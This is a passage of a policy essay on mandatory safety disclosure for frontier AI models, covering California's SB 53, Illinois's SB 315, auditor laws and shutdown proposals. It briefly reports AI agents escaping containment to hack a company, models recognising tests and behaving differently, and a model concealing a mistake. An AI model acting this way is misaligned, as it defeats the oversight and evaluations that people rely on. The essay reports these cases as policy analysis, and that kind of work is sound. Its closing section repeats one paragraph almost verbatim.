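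Some supporters of mandatory publication would gain from it. Anthropic describes its proposed framework as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Such a law would change little at Anthropic but require more of any large rival that published less. However, Anthropic also proposed exempting smaller developers, with a suggested threshold of around $100 million in revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital, so the rule would not have burdened most start-ups.

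OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but testified for Illinois's SB 315 alongside Anthropic the following spring. By then it wanted a uniform national standard, which would be cheaper to follow than several sets of rules. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, the company released a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A company can be right to recommend a rule that benefits it, but its support is poor evidence that the rule will change its behavior.

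### Why disclosure may outlast technical rules

A law requiring developers to describe whatever tests they used would still make sense after the tests had changed. A law that named a particular test would soon require companies to run an obsolete one, because a legislature may take a year or more to pass a law and Anthropic says that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months.

John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion from outside the industry in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

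Supporters are probably right that tests become obsolete quickly, and this is easy to check. Their argument is weaker if they claim that disclosure laws avoid the problem, because the threshold of 10^26 operations is itself a technical rule that may become outdated. Letting developers choose their own tests also makes the results harder to compare. If one developer measures help with biological weapons with an exam and another does so by observing novices in a laboratory, a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

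OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for transparency that supports independent scrutiny and evidence-based policy. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including comparable transparency reports, have unstated prerequisites. One is presumably a set of common tests, which somebody would have to keep revising. Supporters want disclosure rules to be both durable and comparable, but improving one weakens the other.

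OpenAI also argues in its blueprint that society should decide how to manage frontier risks through representative government, and that private companies should not decide alone. No experiment could settle this claim, and someone who believes it could favour publication even if publishing never changed a release, because citizens need information to govern themselves. Most supporters, however, also expect publication to change what developers do.

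### From the document to the developer's conduct

A document can make a model safer only if somebody reads it and can respond in a way that matters to the developer. The table lists the main ways this can happen.

| Reader | What the reader must be able to do | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Understand the risks, compare models and switch supplier | Lost sales |
| Investors and insurers | Put a price on the risk and refuse money or cover | Costlier finance and insurance |
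| Researchers and journalists | Use the model, repeat the tests and publish the results | Damage to reputation |
| Employees | Compare the document with what happens inside the company and report a gap safely | Exposure and investigation |
| Rivals | Recognise better practice and expect a reward for matching it | Loss of standing for those who lag |
| Regulators and legislators | Judge the technical content and have the power to act | Penalties or stricter rules |
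| Courts | Compare the developer's conduct with its promises and with reasonable practice | Damages or penalties |

Business customers are the buyers most likely to respond to disclosures. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the new disclosures will reshape contracts with AI suppliers and the checks that companies make before buying. Ordinary users are less able to respond, and some do not even know which model their application uses. Catastrophic risks pose a deeper problem because they fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A bank may switch suppliers because a model leaks its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

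Investors and insurers have a stronger motive to examine a developer's documentation if they expect to pay for a disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of how an operator manages risk can reduce its liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. The paper also describes how managers in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster. An insurer that saw only the paperwork could have missed the problem.

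Bommasani and colleagues prefer public documents to confidential ones mainly because researchers, journalists and citizens are often the first to identify harm from a technology. But researchers also need permission to test models against those documents. Some companies' terms of service forbid safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for it.

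Employees do not need that permission because they already know what happened in the tests. A published framework lets them compare the company's conduct with its stated commitments. This may be the most reliable route, provided the framework is specific and employees trust the legal protection. The effect on rivals is harder to predict. A developer that reads a competitor's system card may copy a good safeguard, or may find that the competitor does less than expected and relax its own efforts.

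Regulators can act only within their powers. If a California developer honestly reports a danger, follows its own framework and still releases the model, only the legislature can apply pressure, and it would need to read the report and change the law.

In court, a claimant would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm and that the developer had been careless. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts measure carelessness against reasonable practice, even where a whole industry does less. In 1932, a court held that a tugboat's owners had breached their duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly sailed without one. Published frameworks could help a judge decide what a reasonable AI developer does. They could protect a company that had followed good practice, or provide evidence against one that had described a danger in its system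 card and done little about it.

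## The case against disclosure mandates

Most opponents of disclosure mandates would rely largely on the courts instead and let developers decide what to publish. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, several free-market institutes, and the developers that lobbied against SB 53. Some reject any new duty on people who build models, while others would accept having to disclose a short list of facts, or a single federal law.

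### Regulating use instead of development

Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, states the firm's main principle in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). Governments, he argues, have long regulated what people do with a technology and left engineers free to build it. No single law governs how to make a computer, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. Congress put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol computers use to exchange data over a network, or on the protocols behind websites and email. The law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but does not regulate how manufacturers make hammers. In Perault's view, a law that sorts models by the mathematics used to create them burdens developers, especially start-ups, without making it easier to convict anyone of fraud.

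Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee that European regulators treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime. In testimony to another committee, he asked for a moratorium on new AI mandates. His complaint about presumed guilt fits a licensing system better than it fits SB 53, which lets a developer release a model without proving anything to an official. The hammer comparison also fits SB 53 poorly, because the law is closer to a rule that a manufacturer must publish its strength tests than to a rule about how to forge the head. TCP/IP's designers published its specification, so anyone could look for flaws in it, whereas outsiders normally cannot see a frontier model's weights or full test results.

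Perault's principle is harder to apply when nobody misuses the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). No customer was involved. Opponents can consistently answer that OpenAI was itself the user and should pay for the damage. But a court would then have to examine how the company tested and contained its models, and disclosure laws require developers to describe those practices before anything goes wrong. Supporters also object that a penalty afterward is a poor remedy for a disaster that kills more than 50 people.

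### What existing law already covers

The second argument is that existing law already prohibits most of the conduct that worries legislators. Perault lists fraud, civil rights, antitrust and consumer-protection law, none of which makes an exception for AI. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* adds that the Federal Trade Commission and many state attorneys general can prosecute unfair or deceptive business practices, and that they mainly need more money, staff and technical training. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* advises Congress to address new risks only where existing laws have demonstrably fallen short.

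Opponents argue that a developer already risks a lawsuit for deception if it falsely claims to have tested whether its model would help with weapons, and that anyone it injures through carelessness can sue for damages. A disclosure statute adds a penalty for missing documents. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

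Supporters reply that a law against deception applies only when a company has deceived someone. A company that publishes nothing about weapons risks has usually made no claim that a prosecutor could challenge, although some omissions can mislead too. SB 53 requires large developers to state their position and forbids them to lie. Published frameworks would also help in negligence cases, where the a16z roadmap proposes that judges consider whether a company took good-faith precautions in line with industry best practice. The firm itself accepts that existing law may have gaps, since its roadmap calls for the Justice Department to look for them and recommend fixes.

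A lawsuit may soon test the argument. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state wants to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If the state won under laws older than SB 53, the opponents' case would be considerably stronger, but the objection about timing would remain, since the state sued after the attacks.

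### Immature tests and defensive writing

Opponents also argue that the science of testing models is too new for legislators to prescribe a form for reporting it. Juan Londono (2026) favours light-touch federal regulation that addresses core concerns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. In the Washington Examiner, Londono warned against rigid rules that could stifle a fast-moving technology before people fully understand its benefits.

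The 10^26-operation threshold could become outdated as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If that continued, four years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, developers could match it with about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many. The law would still cover the older model but not the equally capable new one.

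The objection is weaker for the tests themselves, because SB 53 lets developers choose them. Chamber of Progress made the opposite complaint, that the law creates a "compliance minefield without clear standards" and leaves companies to guess what is enough. Legislators cannot easily satisfy both groups of critics. An opponent could reasonably conclude that legislators should wait until the field has settled on better tests, but waiting would also delay the evidence that disclosure might supply.

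Mandates could also make the documents less informative. In *AI Model Facts*, an essay proposing a short public label for models, Perault argues that penalties for inaccurate or incomplete information make compliance very expensive, because a company must make sure that its documentation contains no errors. Suppose an engineer writes that a model twice concealed a mistake and that the team does not know why. To avoid a penalty, a cautious lawyer might replace this with three paragraphs on the general difficulty of evaluating AI systems, which would be less informative but harder to attack in court.

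The Reason Foundation has a similar concern about California's confidential filings. Developers must submit quarterly summaries even if nothing has changed, and unless officials analyse them well, the filings could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks.

SB 53 protects good-faith mistakes, which should reduce developers' incentive to write defensively. Voluntary system cards also create this incentive. If deception law already covers false safety claims, as opponents of mandates maintain, lawyers already have a reason to check every sentence. A mandate could strengthen the incentive, but judging by how much requires comparing developers' documents from before and after SB 53 took effect.

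### The "AI Model Facts" label

Andreessen Horowitz accepts some mandates. Perault proposes that the law require a brief fact sheet, like the nutrition label on food, to help people choose a model and use it sensibly. He compares it to registering a website, which requires little more than the owner's name and contact details. In his view, legislators could set basic guidelines on presentation but should leave the format flexible.

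The duty would apply to developers of base models, which other companies adapt. These developers would publish a sheet with each new model and correct it if they learned that an important item had changed or was wrong. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model would be exempt, because it may not know how the original was trained. If legislators did require disclosure from such a start-up, Perault would limit it to facts the start-up knows, such as its own location or its model's test scores.

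The firm's roadmap revises the list, exempts "less powerful models" and protects trade secrets and model weights. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* places the roadmap after the signing of SB 53. The table compares both versions of the list with the basic transparency report that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer.

| Item | *AI Model Facts* | a16z roadmap | SB 53, basic report |
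|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Location of headquarters | Who built the model | Website and means of contact |
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Period covered by training data | End date | Yes | No |
| Languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of input and output | No | Both | Output only |
| Intended uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terms or restrictions on use | Link to terms | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on standard benchmarks | Possibly | No | No |
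| Assessment of catastrophic risk | No | No | No; large developers must add a summary |

A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue would publish nearly the same page under the roadmap's list as under California's basic report. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the largest companies, which SB 53 also requires to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. Perault regards predictions about future risks as speculative and subjective, and doubts that the constitution allows the state to compel companies to make them.

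His label would help a customer who wants a model that works in Portuguese or covers recent events, but it would not show whether the model can help make a weapon, what safeguards the developer added or whether outsiders tested it. The later proposal omits benchmark scores, which were the only measure of performance in the original.

For the most serious dangers, Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap suggests that a technical federal office instead identify and test the abilities that matter for national security, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. This is a serious alternative, since government testers have less reason than a developer to make the results look good. But they need access to the models, which so far they have by agreement. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with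 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The public would learn the results only if the government published them. The exemption for less powerful models would also need a dividing line, perhaps one based on the mathematics that Perault objected to in January 2025.

### Does a light duty lead to a heavy one?

In September 2025, as California's legislature prepared to vote on SB 53, Albergotti reported that AI companies opposed the bill as the start of a slippery slope. OpenAI warned legislators that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, began as a seemingly simple requirement to check that building projects would not harm the environment, but it has since caused long legal battles that many people blame for the state's housing shortage.

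The prediction has been partly borne out in California. Mondaq's legal commentary *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (June 2025) suggested that the state might start with transparency, then add outside evaluation and finally adopt comprehensive regulation. In February 2026 Senator Wiener said that the mandatory audits missing from SB 53 might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

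Soon after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, the September laws on verifiers and auditors, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of on-site auditors and an emergency shutdown mechanism, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

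The resulting recommendations appeared in mid-November, less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53. They would replace companies' own standards with state standards, Random Lengths News reports. They had no legal force without the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Newsom then drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

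So the opponents predicted the direction correctly, and supporters had never hidden it. In a Carnegie report published a week before the recommendations, Singer, Ziosi and others wrote that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter". It is much less clear that the disclosure law caused what followed, because legislators had already passed audits and a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, a year before they passed SB 53.

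For months after SB 53 passed, it also encouraged lighter rules. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's lighter text. The CSIS study, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed and that none of the newer ones in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York required a shutdown capability. Illinois kept compulsory audits, however. Newsom's order followed a series of security incidents that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face, which are a more likely cause of the order than a year of published documents.

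A government that refuses to start with light rules can still end up imposing heavy controls, as happened in Washington. The federal government had no disclosure law in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House then asked the company not to expand access, although it had no specific authority to block a release, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". CSIS reports that in June the government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another model, Fable.

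SB 53 probably made California's next step easier. The state already had legal definitions, an office to receive reports and a set of company documents, and Newsom's order asked whether outsiders should verify those documents. The comparison with CEQA is less convincing, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 and developers do not need approval before a release. The Reason Foundation describes another way disclosure could lead to heavier rules, in which reports become empty checklists and legislators lose patience. Companies that fear stricter laws therefore have some reason to make their reports useful.

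### Who changed position in 2026

Thierer and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, are among the firmest opponents of new mandates. In September 2026 Sacks argued that developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In March the White House had proposed federal legislation to override state laws. The blogger Zvi objected in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that the proposals contained no transparency requirement in return. After the Mythos release the administration briefly considered compulsory review before deployment, CSIS reports, but it settled on a voluntary scheme.

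Start-up founders and investors welcomed this restraint at San Francisco's Tech Week in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called self-policing "no substitute for hard law".

The Reason Foundation accepts SB 53 as long as it stays narrow, and Londono would accept a light federal law. Andreessen Horowitz takes a similar position, which has shifted only a little. In February 2025 Perault already wanted a federal law that kept regulators far from model development, according to Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). In a16z's 2026 discussion *Catching Up on the Current Moment*, the firm's policy staff said it had become apparent that the federal government needed to legislate.

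Among the opponents, OpenAI changed its position the most. It lobbied against SB 53 but later testified for the stricter Illinois bill. Some who already favoured disclosure now want more. Newsom has revived the shutdown idea he rejected in 2024. Anthropic proposed a transparency law in 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

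In June 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal law with transparency rules similar to SB 53's. The draft also required regular audits by licensed bodies, which would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate model development. House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, and Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections.

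## The case that disclosure alone is too weak

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had proposed a transparency law a year earlier, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes his essay at length. Amodei wanted to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could accelerate those dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests.

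People who think disclosure alone is too weak argue that a published document can omit what matters, be false, or be accurate but have no effect, and that a law like SB 53 protects only weakly against each of these problems. Few of them object to publication itself.

### Three gaps between a document and a safer model

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these weaknesses as three gaps. It covers only documents about training data, but safety documents have similar problems.

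The specification gap is the difference between what people want to learn from a disclosure and what the law requires developers to disclose. California's AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its training data include personal information, but this does not tell a patient whether a model was trained on her medical records. She would need a way to submit the records and receive a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer one. Similarly, supporters of SB 53 want to know how dangerous a model is, but the law only requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments and their results. It does not require the developer to report how many attempts the model had at each task or how hard testers tried to bring out its abilities, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing both.

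Weak enforcement leaves a gap between what disclosure laws require and what developers do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books gives publishers evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million make violations less attractive. But the attorney general must still find out that a published summary is wrong, and SB 53 assigns no official to compare it with the developer's test records.

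The impact gap can remain even if developers disclose everything accurately. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects has few other models to choose from. The same is true of some safety risks. A customer who read every system card in 2025 would have learned that several leading models might help novices with biological weapons, but might not have found an equally capable model without that risk.

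Legislators could close much of the specification gap by asking for better documents. Shen and colleagues warn against relying on disclosure, but they also recommend ways to improve it, including standard formats and more support for the journalists, academics and nonprofit groups who interpret disclosures for the public. Rishi Bommasani, who is listed first on the California Report, also worked on their paper. Better documents will not close the other two gaps, which require someone with enough access to check what developers write and someone with the power to act on it.

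### Why outsiders cannot confirm a system card

Suppose a system card reports that a new model gave novices almost no help in making a dangerous virus. A university biologist who wants to confirm this buys a subscription and asks the model a question a terrorist might ask. The model refuses, or a separate filter blocks the answer. She has learned that the safeguard works for this question, but not what the model could explain without it. That underlying ability matters because somebody may find a way round the safeguard or steal the model's weights. To measure it, she would need a version without safeguards, which developers have good reason not to give to strangers.

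If she did obtain such a version, she would still have to reconstruct a test that the developer chose, ran and scored. Small decisions, such as how many attempts to allow, can change the result. If the model completes a dangerous task once in every 50 attempts on average, a developer that lets it try ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. With 200 attempts, the chance falls below 2%. A reader who learns only that the model never succeeded cannot tell which of these tests the developer ran.

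The training data raise another difficulty. Shen and colleagues point out that an evaluation is valid only if its questions were absent from the data, and that outsiders without access to the data can at best look for signs of overlap in the model's behaviour. Overlap inflates scores on knowledge tests, and it could make a model look safer than it is on a safety test if the training data included the answers the testers hoped to see.

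The hardest problem is that models can increasingly recognise a test, as the *International AI Safety Report* warned, and may behave differently during it. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass the biologist's test as it had passed the developer's, and she would learn nothing more by repeating it.

Some claims are easier to refute than to confirm. If a system card states that the model always refuses requests for malware, one transcript in which it complies disproves the claim. Most of the reassuring claims in a system card are that the model lacks some ability or hidden tendency, which is much harder to show. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI systems still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

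Evaluators who work inside the company can overcome several of these obstacles. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Depending on the evaluation, they can see saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers. Each has its own task:

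- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for omissions in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
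- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

This is far more than the biologist could obtain. Apollo will also see behaviours that OpenAI has flagged and records of its interventions, which may help Apollo assess models that behave well only when tested. But OpenAI selected the four organisations, and the agreements are partly a response to political pressure. The company linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories also include Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily, so critics want the law to guarantee it.

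### How audits disappeared from the bills and came back

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits. In March 2025, a draft report by his first group of experts again suggested that an independent outside party evaluate advanced models (CalMatters, 2025). SB 53 did not adopt this suggestion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes the bill as focused on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Legislators had changed the bill by September 2025 "to address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis by the same committee.

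The omission of audits probably had more to do with politics than with any evidence that they do not work. Newsom had rejected a bill that included them, and several of the largest developers were lobbying against even the lighter version. There were also sincere doubts about what an auditor should test. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it expected the law to require some form of third-party testing eventually, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today".

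New York's RAISE Act also ended up without an audit requirement. Once the state had decided to follow SB 53, requiring audits would have been one of the most obvious differences between the two laws.

Illinois legislators had an easier task than California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, so its sponsors did not face the opposition that Senator Scott Wiener had met in California. Legislators had also heard about the companies' own warnings on biological weapons, which made it harder to call the danger speculative. It probably also helped that the audit was modest and its start was delayed.

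### California's rules for auditors

California regulated AI auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws unless they are registered. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on work where a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the matter being audited. Their reports must describe the results, the limits of the audit, how the developer should correct any deficiencies, and whether the developer followed its internal safety standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists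 TechCA among the industry associations that opposed the bill.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show the state its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, and tech trade associations opposed it.

A developer's main legal reason to pay for such an audit is that it might help in court. Under an early draft of the law, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, if somebody sues over harm from a model, the developer's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Even this weaker protection may encourage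 some developers to look for a lenient auditor, so the state's power to refuse or withdraw the title will matter.

Nine days later, on 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The order also asked for advice on whether to adopt stronger measures, including placing verifiers permanently inside frontier companies and having them check frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

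### What the state recommended in November 2026

Newsom appointed four experts to advise on the order: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Goldman said the order dealt with "the hardest questions in AI safety governance", including who verifies a company's safety claims, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

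Newsom announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency developed the report after consulting the expert panel and the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). News reports often attribute the recommendations to the panel instead.

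The report proposes that the state, not each company, set baseline safety standards, and that licensed independent organisations test models throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News, these organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or expertise, and should consider assigning auditors to developers so that companies no longer choose their own.

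Other recommendations would expand disclosure. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and reveal how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Contractors and former employees would gain the whistleblower protection that SB 53 gives to current staff.

The proposed shutdown power goes furthest beyond disclosure. Officials could order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

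The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks. According to Saxena, the legislation Newsom has since drafted would require outside oversight of large developers as well as the shutdown power. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", wording that does not include audits.

The table compares these schemes with OpenAI's agreements and with a framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay.

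| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework; internal controls |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The developer | Compliance with state law; AI risks |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, if enacted | Possibly the state | Models and safeguards, against state standards |
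| Anthropic's June framework | Yes, if enacted | The developer | The developer's latest risk report, its evidence and its redactions |
| OpenAI's agreements | No | OpenAI | Alignment, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests |

### Objections to compulsory audits

Qualified auditors are scarce. The people who understand frontier models best tend to work for the companies that build them, and AB 1405 makes former employees wait a year before they can audit their old work. The wait protects independence but limits the expertise available for audits. Licensed accountants already meet some of AB 1405's independence and reporting requirements, but checking a company's controls does not prepare them to judge an experiment on biological weapons. Supporters reply that a profession will grow once the law creates steady demand for it, and that a delayed start, as in Illinois, leaves time to train people.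 This is plausible, but early audits may be superficial if the demand comes before enough auditors are trained.

Auditors' dependence on developers for future work is a more serious problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, and AB 1405 bans conflicts of interest, but neither rule removes an auditor's wish to be invited back. The best of the proposed remedies seems to be having the state assign the auditor, so that a developer could no longer punish a critical report by hiring somebody else. So far, the November report has only recommended that the state consider this. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a separate national body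 to handle accreditation and funding.

Government testers would not need a developer's repeat business, but they might face political pressure. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Cost is a weaker objection while the duty applies only to large developers, but it becomes more serious if several states each require their own audit. SB 813 tries to limit the duplication by letting auditors reuse work they did for similar requirements, after checking what is missing. Under the November report's proposal, a surcharge on auditors' fees would raise costs further and pay for a public computing service. Apart from audit fees, a licensing system like Amodei's could also delay releases, because a developer might have to hold back a finished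 model until the tests were complete.

Audits could also weaken security. An evaluator with access to source code and unreleased models might leak them or be targeted by a spy, and a firm that audits several developers would hold secrets from all of them. Illinois allows developers to keep sensitive documents on their premises. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, but would otherwise leave them free to publish their concerns. These rules reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Going without audits also carries a security risk, because nobody outside the company would check whether it protects the weights as well as it claims.

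Even a competent, independent auditor is limited by the weaknesses of current tests. If a model behaves differently when it is being evaluated, an auditor may miss this as easily as the developer did, and a certificate could then give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. Continuous access to records from training and internal use should help, which is an argument for embedding evaluators with the developer rather than having them visit once a year.

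### Why audits still need documents

An auditor needs something to check, and in Illinois this is largely the developer's published framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easy to pass. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would read the developer's full risk report and publish a review of whether the analysis is rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the main conclusions. The public could make little sense of this review without also seeing the report.

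State standards would reduce this dependence. A verifier could test a model against a state rule even if the developer had published nothing, and could send the results directly to officials. The verifier would still need the developer's internal records to know how the model had been trained and monitored. If the findings stayed confidential, citizens would also have to trust the officials who read them, including any who were reluctant to admit they had missed a warning.

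Audits therefore cannot replace documentation, and they can replace publication only for readers willing to let the state judge on their behalf. They also do not give anyone the power to act. Under the Illinois law, an auditor who finds that a developer has followed a weak framework will have to report that it complied, and the developer can go ahead with the release.

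## Would developers publish as much without a law?

Opponents of a mandate say that developers already publish much of what is useful. A result in economics called "unravelling" suggests they could be right, at least in some markets. If buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981.

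### How unravelling works

Suppose the quality of products in a market is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and can prove it for free. Buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect.

Suppose products' ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay $1 for each point they expect. If no seller discloses a rating, buyers expect the average and pay $50. Every seller above 50 can then get a higher price by proving its product's rating. Once they have all done so, buyers know that a silent seller's product rates between 0 and 50, so they pay only $25 for it. Now every seller above 25 gains by disclosing, then every seller above 12.5, and so on until only the seller at 0 has nothing to gain and buyers know every product's rating without a law.

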